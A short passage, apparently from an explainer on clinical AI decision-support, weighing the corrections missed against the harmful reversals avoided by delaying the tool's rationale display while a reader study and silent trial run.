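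Testing also delays rationales that would have helped. If clinicians at a hospital use the tool for 5,000 decisions a month, waiting three months to display the rationale from the earlier worked example would mean missing 405 corrections and avoiding 240 harmful reversals. That is a net loss if the two are equally serious, although the hospital could not have known these numbers without testing. The hospital can shorten the wait by running the reader study and the silent trial at the same time. Once the silent trial has shown the advice is accurate enough, clinicians can use the tool without the full rationale until the reader study is finished.
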